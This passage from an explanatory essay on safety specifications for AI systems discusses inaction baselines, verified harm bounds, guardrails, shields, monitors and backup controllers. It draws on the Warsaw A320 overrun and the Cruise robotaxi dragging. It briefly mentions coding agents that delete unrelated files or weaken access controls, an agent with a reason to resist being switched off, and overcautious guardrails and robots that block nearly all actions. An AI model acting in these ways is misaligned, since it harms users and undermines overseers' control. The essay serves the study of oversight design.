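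The inaction baseline gets this case right, because the vase would be whole if the agent had stayed at home. But closing the door is a kind of offsetting, like putting the rescued vase back on the belt. People want the agent to undo the side effects of its task but not the purpose of the task, and none of the three baselines distinguishes the two. The forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) suggests using the inaction baseline and leaving the distinction to the task reward. If the agent earns reward for as long as the vase is whole, it won't put the vase back on the belt.

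Lindner and colleagues object that not every task has a clear finished state. An agent that keeps earning points after finishing also has a reason to resist being turned off. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

### Do-nothing comparisons in current AI agents

AI agents now edit files, send messages and change system settings, so side effects are a practical problem. *VeriHarm-Bench* examines "harmful success", in which a coding agent completes a harmless task but deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls on the way. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects the early research on reversibility with newer safeguards for language-model agents, including one that blocks hard-to-reverse actions.

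*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language models. Several weaker models score each action a stronger model might take, and the penalty is the total amount by which these scores differ from the scores for a baseline action. The weight of the penalty rises after a harmful action and falls after a harmless one. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, the long-run average loss, which measures harm from 0 to 1, will not exceed a target the user sets.

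The proof assumes that the baseline action never causes loss. Overman and Bayati tested the method on text adventure games, which have no option to do nothing, so they used whichever option involved the fewest ethical violations as the baseline. They counted only violations beyond that minimum, which makes the assumption true by definition. But the least bad option then counts as harmless even when every option is bad.

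In one game, the violation rate was 21.5 per cent without the penalty and 10.9 per cent with a target of 10 per cent. Always taking the baseline action eliminated violations, but the average reward fell from 54 to 35. In a test on coding agents, the baseline was a brief attempt at the task, and violation rates again stayed close to their targets. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, the main worry of advocates of guaranteed safe AI.

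An agent can also avoid a penalty for departing from inaction by doing nothing. *RLVP* (2026) reports that agents trained on a penalty alone, with no reward for results, completed no tasks in any run.

### What a verified bound inherits

The May 2026 plan for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, by Ammann, gives an example of a specification that the programme wants to be able to express. It would cap the chance of harm relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, which the plan calls the "do-nothing counterfactual". Since this bound limits only harm, it gives an agent no reason to undo a rescue. But somebody has to define which outcome counts as harmful, and the grid-world penalties were meant to avoid the need for such a definition.

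A small calculation shows how the bound depends on the baseline. Let $h(s)$ be the probability of harm if the AI does nothing from state $s$ on. Suppose a proof shows that no action raises this probability by more than $\varepsilon$, on average, compared with doing nothing at that step. If the AI acts for $T$ steps and then stops, the increases can add up to at most $T\varepsilon$, so

$$P(\text{harm})\le h(s_0)+T\varepsilon,$$

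where $s_0$ is the starting state. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, 10,000 steps add at most one percentage point. For a cleaning robot in a quiet house, $h(s_0)$ is close to zero and the guarantee is strong. For an AI that takes over a car already moving along a motorway, $h(s_0)$ is close to 1, so the AI can crash the car without violating the bound.

The step-by-step version can also be far too strict. Vika gives the example of a car that has to accelerate to reach its destination and will later come to a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. If the car did nothing after accelerating, it would hit the pedestrian. An agent with a stepwise penalty is penalized for that collision when it accelerates, and then has no reason to brake. Under a strict limit on $h$, the car could never set off, even if it were certain to brake later.

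A verifier can avoid this by comparing the whole policy, including braking, with a world in which the AI never acts. This is the inaction baseline again, and the bound still contains $h(s_0)$.

Chance adds another difficulty. Krakovna and colleagues imagine someone who walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. An AI that kept this person out and broke the vase itself one time in ten would leave the overall probability unchanged, so a bound on that probability would allow it. To forbid this, φ has to compare what the AI did with what would have happened on that particular occasion. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation, where a programmer can replay the same random events.

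### Doing nothing on a power grid

The example domains in Ammann's plan include energy dispatch, medical-device controllers and healthcare triage. In each, "doing nothing" could mean several things. For an AI that balances supply and demand on a power grid, it could mean that the AI stops sending commands, or that it leaves its last settings in place, which might work until demand rises in the evening. It could also mean that the company never installed the AI and human operators still run the grid.

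Suppose the chance of a serious blackout within a year is 99 per cent if nobody controls the grid and 2 per cent under human operators. A proof that the AI adds at most one percentage point to the risk would allow a blackout every year if the baseline is an uncontrolled grid, but would limit the chance to 3 per cent if the baseline is human operators. The AI, the world model and the method of proof could be the same in both cases.

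The same problem arises when an AI treats a patient on a ventilator. If the baseline is a ventilator that stops moving air, almost any treatment counts as an improvement. If the baseline is a nurse who adjusts the ventilator when the patient's condition changes, the AI has to do about as well as the nurse.

Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent didn't cause it. In a comment on her post, Krakovna compared doing nothing to never having been deployed, and said that a death in the meantime would not be the agent's responsibility. Lindner and colleagues think a baseline should be a safe policy. The two views usually lead to the same choice for a cleaning robot, but not for an AI in charge of a ventilator, because people have stopped making other arrangements for the patient.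 Lindner and colleagues say that designing safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control is an open problem.

### A baseline fixed by law, custom or contract

The best reply is that people with duties already have baselines. A nurse can't defend switching off a ventilator by saying that the patient would have died without one. The hospital's rules and the profession's standards set the care the patient is due, and φ could use that care as the AI's baseline. The right baseline doesn't have to be derived mathematically if an institution has already chosen one and the people affected can challenge it.

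*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) takes this approach for agents that make payments, change databases or deploy code. A contract lists the relevant outside systems and can specify which action counts as doing nothing. An action has a side effect if it leaves one of those systems different from how doing nothing would have left it, and the agent can't undo the difference within agreed limits of time and cost.

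In its 201 test tasks, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead counts a change as collateral damage if it falls outside what the user authorised. Another possibility, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) attributes to Kosoy, is to compare the AI with one that always hands the decision to a human. On the power grid, this would mean comparing the AI with the human operators.

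For a bounded task, this reply largely succeeds. A grid company and its regulator could agree on a maximum blackout rate and on which failures, such as those caused by storms, don't count against the AI. The verifier could then check the AI against a definite standard, and anyone who thought the standard too lax could say so before the AI took over.

The agreement is still a partial specification, though. If it lists financial records and databases but not the local river, an AI that can save money by polluting the river has a reason to do so.

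A baseline taken from custom can also disappear. After an AI has run a grid for 20 years, there may be no experienced human operators left to compare it with. The regulator could record their performance before they leave, but standards set for an old grid may not suit a new one. Choosing a baseline is harder for an AI that acts across a whole economy, because no contract or custom establishes what the economy would have been like without it.

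## Hazards that the specification leaves out

Even when everyone agrees on a baseline, a proof covers only the harms that φ includes and that the world model $m$ can represent. Suppose a hospital robot's model tracks where everyone is in a corridor but has no variable for water on the floor. A proof that the robot injures nobody could hold in the model even if the real robot leaks water and someone slips on it, because people in the model can't slip.

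In general, the state of the world can be written as $(x, y)$, where the model $m$ describes $x$ and leaves out $y$. The specification φ can then depend only on $x$. Two situations with the same $x$ get the same score even if something in $y$ is killing someone in one of them, and a more careful proof doesn't change that.

### How hazards escape

Sometimes people omit a known hazard from the specification because they judge that it doesn't matter. The seL4 developers knowingly left timing out of their model and tell their users so. But an engineer who thinks a hazard is too unlikely to matter may not write it down.

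An assumption about the surroundings can also become false over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that has covered a million miles safely. That record stops being a good guide if human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. They think designers should assume that conditions will change, because the use of powerful AI is itself likely to create unfamiliar situations.

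Behaviours that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose two AI systems control car chargers on the same cable, and each provably draws no more than 60 per cent of the cable's capacity. Each proof assumes that everything else on the cable draws less than 40 per cent, which was true when engineers measured it. If both run at their limits, they draw 120 per cent.

An optimiser makes these gaps more dangerous by searching for plans that use them. Accidents in Warsaw and San Francisco show that a specification can also miss hazards when no optimiser is involved. In both cases, a rule meant for safety did not have its intended effect. Nobody had proved either system safe as a whole, so the accidents are not failures of formal verification.

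### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

Besides wheel brakes, an airliner has spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings and destroy lift, and thrust reversers, which direct the engines' thrust forwards. Using either at the wrong moment in flight could bring the aircraft down, so the A320's computers kept them locked until it was on the ground. That required a definition of "on the ground". According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the conditions were:

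- for the spoilers, that the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, or that the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots;
- for the reversers, that both shock absorbers were compressed.

Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms. The wheel brakes had a separate condition based on how fast the wheels were turning.

The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change of wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift close to the ground. They added 20 knots to their approach speed as a reserve, which Lufthansa's manual allowed if the runway was long enough. According to the notes to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, if the expected loss of speed never comes, the aircraft lands fast and its wings still carry some of its weight. The tower's last report put the wind ahead and to the right. But a storm front was crossing the airport,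 and the aircraft touched down with a tailwind of about 18 knots, above its limit of 10.

The pilot banked to the right against the crosswind, so the right wheels touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left wheels touched nine seconds and 755 metres later. Until then the aircraft did not meet the definition of "landed" built into its systems, so the spoilers and reversers stayed locked, and the crew could not override the lock. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots. The Main Commission estimated that it would have needed about 310 more metres to stop, less than half the distance it had covered on its right wheels alone.

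The computers never deployed the spoilers or reversers in the air, so a proof of that property would have been correct. The rule was conservative because it withheld the braking aids whenever evidence of a landing was incomplete. But a conservative specification is safe only if inaction is safe. Inaction is safe for a DNA synthesiser, but not for a landing aircraft, which can overrun the runway if it brakes too late.

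Adding speed for windshear, banking against a crosswind and locking the reversers until the wheels are down are each reasonable, but together they used up much of the runway. The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, since the crew landed despite the tailwind and could still have abandoned the landing. It added that the aircraft's design had limited their use of the brakes.

### The pull-over in San Francisco

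On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, ran her over and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The software was following a rule for what to do after a collision. The rule was meant to minimise safety risks and other disruption, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, a filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. It made the car pull out of traffic in many cases and stay where it was in others. Pulling over is often sensible, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause another crash or block an ambulance.

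The choice depended partly on which side of the car had been hit. A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop, but a side collision led to a pull-over. Cruise (2024) filed an investigation with a California regulator that includes an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. According to that analysis, the collision system's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg just before the impact, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the rule required it to be, but the edge of the lane was mislabelled on its map.

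Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software applied the rule as written, but with the wrong position for the woman. As a cautious default, the collision system treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a vulnerable person, so it didn't matter that the car had stopped recognising her as a pedestrian. The designers had no equally cautious default for a person's position.

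Such a manoeuvre aims for what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the standard defining the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the remaining risk is not minimal. Koopman thinks a car should not move after a collision until the position of everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it, is unambiguous.

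The same analysis shows that a system can represent a hazard in its model without treating it as one. Almost five seconds before the taxi hit the woman, the paths its software predicted for her and the other car were consistent with a collision between them. The software didn't account for that possibility, and the taxi kept accelerating. Cruise staff later described expecting the car to track a pedestrian through such a crash as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical."

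### Hazard analysis before design

Engineers usually look for hazards before they write a specification. They list the accidents they want to prevent and work back to the combinations of events that could cause each one. A fault tree sets out these combinations and lets engineers attach probabilities to them. For example, an accident might require two parts to fail. If the parts fail independently, each at most once in 1,000 uses, the accident happens at most once in a million uses.

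Analysts have to know already that the failures are independent. A single event kept both of the A320's alternative conditions for deploying its spoilers from being met, although having two looks like protection against a fault in either one. While the left wheel was in the air, its shock absorber was not compressed and the wheel was not spinning on the runway.

The analysts also have to know what kind of failure to look for. Nothing in the Cruise car broke, so a search for parts that might break would have missed the problem. Koopman urges attention to "functional insufficiencies", where a system works as its designers intended but the design isn't good enough. Koopman also warns developers not to let their own sense of which scenarios are reasonable override methodical safety engineering.

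Even so, a hazard analysis might well have prevented the dragging. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The analysts only needed to ask when it is dangerous to move a car that has just hit something, which they could have done without imagining this particular crash. Hazard analysis is good at finding dangers that competent people already understand, but it is much less likely to find one that arises from a plan no human would think of.

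### Permitting only listed actions

Designers can list the permitted actions and forbid everything else, as with the DNA synthesiser that makes only sequences biologists have cleared. They then have to know that every action on the list is safe in any situation where the system might take it.

This is fairly plausible for DNA, because a sequence's effects depend largely on the sequence itself. But a customer might order several cleared fragments and join them into something dangerous, so the biologists would have to consider combinations too.

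A list of permitted actions is much harder to write for a machine on a city street. Almost anyone would permit a driverless car to pull over slowly to the side of the road, and this is usually safe, but not when someone is under the car. So the list has to pair actions with situations, and the system has to recognise which situation it is in. Cruise's collision rule already worked roughly like this, with a response for each kind of collision, and it failed because the software misidentified the kind of collision.

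The system also needs something safe to do in situations that the specification doesn't list. An aircraft that is moving at 150 knots and has used half its runway has no safe default comparable to leaving a parked car where it is.

### Allowing for more than can happen

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects relevant to φ and, where feasible, to over-approximate them. An over-approximating model allows everything that could happen along with some things that couldn't, so a proof that holds for every possibility in the model also holds for the real ones.

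This would probably have helped in San Francisco. If the software had kept a set of places where the woman might be, instead of settling on one, the set would have grown to include the space in front of and under the car when the software lost track of her. A rule that let the car move only if moving was safe for every place in the set would then have kept it still, without any new sensor.

But designers still have to know which quantities to be uncertain about. A thousand models of the hospital corridor may disagree about how fast people walk, but if none of them includes water on the floor, they all miss that hazard. The guarantee carries over to the real corridor only if at least one model in the set is right about everything that affects φ, and nobody can establish that by studying the models alone. Designers also can't solve the problem by allowing for every possibility. If other drivers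 may do anything a car can physically do, a crash is always possible and no policy passes verification.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes methods that keep every model that is consistent with the data and accept a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. These methods need a lot of data and don't scale to general problems. The paper gives the example of a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the robot has rarely been there and hasn't seen the forklifts that use it. Checking every plausible model would reveal the danger only if some of the models included forklifts.

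### Monitors and backup controllers

Since $m$ will sometimes be wrong, another defence is to detect when. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a design for a driverless car in which monitors check the world model's assumptions while the car is driving. If an assumption is about to fail, a backup system takes over. The backup has to meet only a smaller core specification, and its world model makes weaker assumptions.

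The designers have to know which assumptions to monitor, and the car's sensors have to be able to check them. The backup also needs an action that is safe from whatever state the car is in at the handover, and enough time to carry it out:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{switch}} + t_{\text{recover}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

The Cruise pull-over was a kind of backup, meant to bring the car to a safer state after a collision. But it relied on the same object tracking that had just lost the pedestrian, so one error compromised both the normal driving and the backup.

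A different monitor did help. About four seconds into the pull-over, the software detected that one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, because the woman's body was resisting the car's movement. It treated this as a sign that the car could no longer drive properly and stopped it about three seconds later. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. This monitor responded to a situation that nobody had listed, without identifying the cause. But the harm began as soon as the car moved, about seven seconds before it stopped.

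People can also serve as the backup. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Waiting for them would have been much safer than moving, and Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote help after any collision. In Warsaw, the aircraft's logic kept the crew from using the spoilers and thrust reversers. The Main Commission recommended that Airbus study whether crews could override that logic in an emergency. Such an override protects against a mistaken rule, but it also lets a pilot who wrongly believes the aircraft has landed use the spoilers and reversers in the air.

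Work from 2026 suggests that monitors for unfamiliar situations still depend heavily on knowledge that designers may not have. Delgrange reviews techniques that include shields, which block unsafe actions while a system is learning. These techniques either presuppose an accurate model of everything that matters for safety, require fully known dynamics, or don't scale to large problems. A shield that needs an accurate model can't be relied on to detect that the model is wrong. As an untested research agenda, Delgrange proposes that agents should continually measure how well their models match the world, and that a verifier should mark a route such as the forklift shortcut as uncertified until the evidence is good enough.

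Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, survey the safety of learned world models and explain how a model can predict well and still miss a danger. Some models keep only the information that is useful for their task. Such a model can treat two situations as the same because they predict the same reward, even if they differ in the one variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one. A monitor that checks for unexpected rewards would detect nothing wrong until the accident. In another example, a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, so its model predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it. By the time the obstacle reappears, the robot may be unable to stop. Wang and colleagues also warn that components that share data and internal representations can fail together, which limits how much protection a monitor can add if it is built from the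 model it checks.

### Short deployments with renewed checks

Letting a system run for only a short time, and checking it before renewing its permission, limits how long a hazard can go unnoticed. This works only if the hazard appears during the trial and the people doing the checks recognise it.

The San Francisco crash was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. If a hazard causes an accident once every five million miles on average, a 100,000-mile trial has about a 2 per cent chance of revealing it, and a million-mile trial has about an 18 per cent chance.

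The checkers also need truthful reports. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash, but the company left it out of its reports to the regulator one day and ten days later. According to Koopman, the chief executive justified keeping the fleet on the road by calling the crash an extremely rare event. Cruise stopped driverless operations in California only when the state suspended its permits, three weeks after the crash.

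In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the company's description, quoted by NHTSA, a car might try to pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise corrected this rule only after a car following it had injured someone. People may accept repairs made after an injury for taxis, but they can't rely on them for a hazard that could kill everyone the first time.

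### Deferring to a mentor when unsure

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent to handle hazards that nobody has listed. The agent keeps a set of world models that are plausible given its experience, and it judges each plan by the lowest expected reward under any of them. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human or a policy already known to be safe. Roughly, it does this when the mentor might earn more reward than the agent can count on earning alone.

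Suppose the warehouse's main corridor is worth 0.7 according to every model. The shortcut is worth 1 according to models without forklifts and 0 according to a model with them. An agent that averaged over the models and was 90 per cent confident there were no forklifts would value the shortcut at 0.9 and take it. The pessimistic agent values it at 0 and takes the corridor. If the corridor were blocked, the pessimistic agent would have a strong reason to call the mentor.

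Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as close to 1 as its designers want, avoid causing a given kind of event that has never happened before. The designers don't have to define the event in the agent's objective. In the long run, the agent also performs at least about as well as its mentor and asks the mentor for help less and less often.

This defence addresses an incomplete φ more directly than the others do, but it relies on knowledge built into the choice of models. The proof assumes that the agent starts with a class of models that includes both the real environment and models in which the event to be avoided leads to the worst possible reward. How pessimistic the agent has to be depends on the event, so designers who can't describe the event can't easily tell how much pessimism is enough. The agent is also an idealisation that would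 need far more computing power than any real system has.

A practical version would have to detect its own uncertainty. The Cruise software classified the collision as a side impact and acted on that immediately, so the remote staff had no chance to intervene before the car moved.

The mentor has to be reliable too. If the mentor has already done something harmful, the harm is no longer unprecedented, and the theorem doesn't rule out the agent repeating it. A mentor can also misread a situation in the same way as the learner. The captain flying the aircraft into Warsaw was taking a flight test after 90 days without flying, and an instructor sat beside him in command. The Main Commission found that the instructor had given him too much independence. It also concluded that the bounce of the right wheels had misled the crew into thinking both sets of wheels were on the runway.

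## How caution in the specification costs usefulness

A broader world model, a list of permitted actions and a pessimistic agent all guard against overlooked hazards by ruling out more of what an AI could do, including some useful actions. For example, a warehouse robot that avoids a shortcut because there might be forklifts loses time whenever there are none.

### The shrinking set of permitted policies

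Let $\Pi_\varphi$ be the set of policies that meet φ. If someone adds a second prohibition, ψ, only the policies that meet both remain:

$$\Pi_{\varphi\wedge\psi}=\Pi_\varphi\cap\Pi_\psi\subseteq\Pi_\varphi.$$

Adding rules to a specification shrinks the set of allowed policies, so the best policy left can't be better at the task than the best one in the original set. It may be equally good, since a rule against carrying explosives doesn't slow down a robot that delivers lunches. But the effects of rules about things the task involves add up. Suppose a delivery robot has 1,000 possible routes and each new rule excludes a tenth of those that remain. After 20 rules, about 120 routes are left, and after 50, about five.

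Adding possibilities to the world model $m$ has the same effect. A policy must satisfy φ in every world that $m$ allows, so allowing more worlds can rule out policies but never admit new ones.

If people keep adding prohibitions to a specification, the last policy still permitted is usually to do nothing. For a system that lands an aircraft or runs a ventilator, even doing nothing breaks a rule. Then no policy is permitted, and the specification φ doesn't help in choosing the least bad option.

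Cautious specifications reduce an AI's usefulness most on open-ended tasks. Suppose a company asks an AI to reorganise its deliveries across a country. Any new plan sends some vans down roads they would not otherwise use, which slightly raises the risk to somebody on those roads, even if the plan prevents accidents overall. A rule against raising anyone's risk would forbid every plan except the present one. Partly for this reason, D'Alessandro defines a safe AI as one that does no "undue" harm, and leaves engineers, regulators and ethicists to decide which harms are undue.

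### A million small risks

A long task also requires the risk at each step to be very small. As with errors in the world model, the chance of getting through $n$ independent steps safely is $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is now the probability that a step violates φ. If $p$ is one in a million, the chance of completing a million steps safely is about 37 per cent. For that chance to reach 99 per cent, $p$ must be about one in a hundred million.

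If violations tend to happen together, the chance of avoiding them all is higher than if they were independent. Whatever the pattern, the total risk over $n$ steps can't exceed $np$, where $p$ is the risk per step. A risk of one in a hundred million per step is therefore always enough for a 99 per cent chance of avoiding any violation over a million steps.

A limit this low can exclude safe steps. If a verifier could only establish that a step's risk is below one in ten million, it would have to reject the step even if the true risk were zero.

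### Robots that freeze in crowds

A robot in a crowd has to predict where people will go and find a path that avoids them. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how this fails when the surroundings become too complex. The planning software classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours, although there is usually a path it could take.

A robot may freeze in a crowd because its predictions become vaguer the further ahead they reach, until the places where people might be cover the whole floor. Several researchers had therefore tried to make the predictions more precise. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that this isn't enough, because a robot can freeze even when it knows exactly where everyone will walk. If a row of people are approaching shoulder to shoulder, a perfect forecast of their paths may contain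 no gap. But people make room for one another, and most will make room for a robot. Trautman's planner therefore predicted the paths of the robot and the people jointly, treating combinations in which they came too close as unlikely. If someone didn't give way, new observations would outweigh the expectation that they would, and the robot would go around.

Trautman tested the planner at busy times in a university dining hall. He followed the robot, stopped it whenever a collision seemed imminent, and counted those runs as unsafe. A planner that ignored cooperation was unsafe in 63 per cent of 126 runs, and the cooperative planner in 19 per cent of 108. Trautman designed the cooperative planner and decided when to stop the robot, which could have biased the comparison, though the difference is large. Both planners usually failed when people were standing almost shoulder to shoulder.

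The planner that expected no cooperation was more dangerous as well as less useful. When it found no way through the crowd, it often sent the robot creeping along the walls, and the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid hitting them. Trautman improved on this planner by using a better $m$, without relaxing the requirement to avoid collisions. But a proof that the cooperative robot is safe would need an assumption about how people make room, which may hold for most diners but not for a small child.

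Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) later found another remedy. In *Frozone*, the robot predicts the area where it might freeze or get in people's way, and steers around it. This reduced the rate of freezing by more than 80 per cent in challenging scenarios.

### Shields

Shields, which override a learning agent's unsafe actions, involve the same trade-off. One kind calculates the probability that an action will lead to a violation and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

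Suppose an agent has three available actions, with violation risks of 2, 3 and 20 per cent. A shield with a threshold of 1 per cent blocks them all. The shield could instead permit any action up to twice as risky as the safest one, which allows the first two. The agent then always has a permitted action, but the shield no longer guarantees any fixed level of safety. If the agent faced the same choice 50 times and always took the safest action, it would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one violation.

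A shield can also prevent the agent from learning that an action is safe. If the shield blocks an action because people know little about it, the agent never tries the action and gathers no evidence. The block may then be permanent unless people supply the evidence another way. Letting the agent explore would solve this, but exploration can cause accidents.

### Assuming that other drivers are reasonable

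A car that had to be safe whatever other drivers did could hardly drive at all. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call an action "absolutely safe" if no accident can follow it. No such action is available to a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, because any surrounding car could swerve into it. They write that avoiding that situation would mean staying in the parking lot.

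The three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology. They proposed a weaker requirement, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), under which a car must never cause an accident and must allow for reasonable mistakes by others. It is a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. For a car following another in a single lane, it sets a minimum distance:

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+$$

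Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate by at most $a$, and afterwards it brakes by at least $b_{\min}$. The front car brakes by at most $b_{\max}$. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the front car covers while stopping. The symbol $[\;]_+$ turns a negative result into zero.

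Whenever the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car has to brake once its response time is over, and keep braking until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. The gap was just large enough when this began, so the cars don't collide. Repeating this argument for every such episode proves that the rear car never hits the front one, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than $b_{\max}$.

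The value of $b_{\max}$ determines how cautious the car is. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, $\rho$ is one second, and $a$, $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$ are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The minimum gap is 103 metres. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, the gap would be 159 metres. With cars five metres long, a lane could carry about 1,000 cars an hour at the shorter gap and 660 at the longer one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because they determine what one driver may assume about another.

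*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised RSS in a theorem prover and proved that it is safe and optimal in the direction of travel. But the requirement differs considerably from what passengers want. If a lorry runs a red light and crushes a car that could not have avoided it, the car has still met the requirement.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving also depends on what a particular society accepts. In a city where drivers don't leave gaps for others, a car that waits for one may wait a very long time.

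### Guardrails based on the worst plausible theory

In RSS, people decide what to expect from other drivers. A guardrail, a program that accepts or rejects each proposed action, can instead learn from data what to expect. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues studied such a guardrail in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). The guardrail weights many theories of how the world works by their prior probability and how well they fit the data.

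They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the members vote, the majority may overrule that member. If the guardrail always acts on the highest estimate of harm, it is safe, but a single absurd theory can block everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest estimate among the theories that are plausible enough. They rank the theories by probability and keep each one that has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. Let $I^\alpha$ be the set they keep, $\tau^*$ the true theory and $H$ the event that harm occurs. If $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)$, where $P(\tau^*)$ is the probability that the true theory had before any data arrived, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

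$$P(H\mid\tau^*,x)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\in I^\alpha}P(H\mid\tau,x)$$

at every step and for every action and situation $x$.

An invented example shows how much depends on $\alpha$:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.2% |
| C | 9% | 20% |
| D | 1% | 90% |

The weighted average of the predictions is about 2.8 per cent. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the guardrail keeps A, B and C and puts the risk at 20 per cent. With $\alpha$ at 0.005, it also keeps D and puts the risk at 90 per cent. Under a limit of 5 per cent, a guardrail that used the average would allow the action, while both cautious versions would reject it, even though the action is almost harmless if A is true.

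Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrail in a simple game. An agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times and learned from experience which ones gave high rewards. If a single reward exceeded a threshold, the game exploded and the agent "died". They designed the game to imitate cases where profit conflicts with safety.

The guardrail rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was close to zero, so there were few deaths and little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when the limit was 10 per cent per action, because 25 actions at that risk carry about a 93 per cent chance of death.

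The guarantee applies only at cautious settings of $\alpha$. The game had 1,024 possible theories, all equally probable at the start. For the bound to hold with 99 per cent confidence, $\alpha$ has to be below about one in 100,000. At the start, an $\alpha$ that small keeps every theory under consideration, so any one of them can block an action. With larger values of $\alpha$, the bound overestimated the risk more often than the theorem promised, but usually underestimated it for the most dangerous actions.

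Some of this caution has a purpose. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another may predict when somebody records it. The data can't distinguish the two while the recording works, so a guardrail that kept only the more probable theory might keep the wrong one. A guardrail with a small enough $\alpha$ probably keeps both, so it could reject an action that would cause harm and hide it.

Bengio and colleagues put overcaution first in their list of open problems. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. The researchers suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's design.

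### Withholding an answer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published in July 2026 by Bengio and colleagues at LawZero and elsewhere, describes a system with two parts. An AI estimates the probability that statements are true, and a guardrail uses those estimates to decide which answers to release. People describe the harmful event $H$ in ordinary language. For example, $H$ might be that the system has reduced people's ability to inspect it or shut it down.

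The guardrail measures the risk that an answer adds in log-odds. If $p_r$ is the probability of $H$ when it releases the answer and $p_w$ the probability when it withholds it, the increase is

$$\Delta=\left[\ln\frac{p_r}{1-p_r}-\ln\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}\right]_+$$

The guardrail withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\theta$. Its estimates average over the plausible readings of $H$, so it never has to settle on one. Suppose $H$ is "someone comes to serious harm". One reading, with a probability of 90 per cent, counts only physical injury, and the chance of harm is 1 per cent with or without the answer. The other reading also counts lasting psychological harm, and the answer raises the chance from 1 to 20 per cent. The average rises from 1 to 2.9 per cent, so $\Delta$ is about 1.1. With $\theta$ at 0.1, the guardrail would withhold the answer, even though the answer adds no risk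 on the more likely reading.

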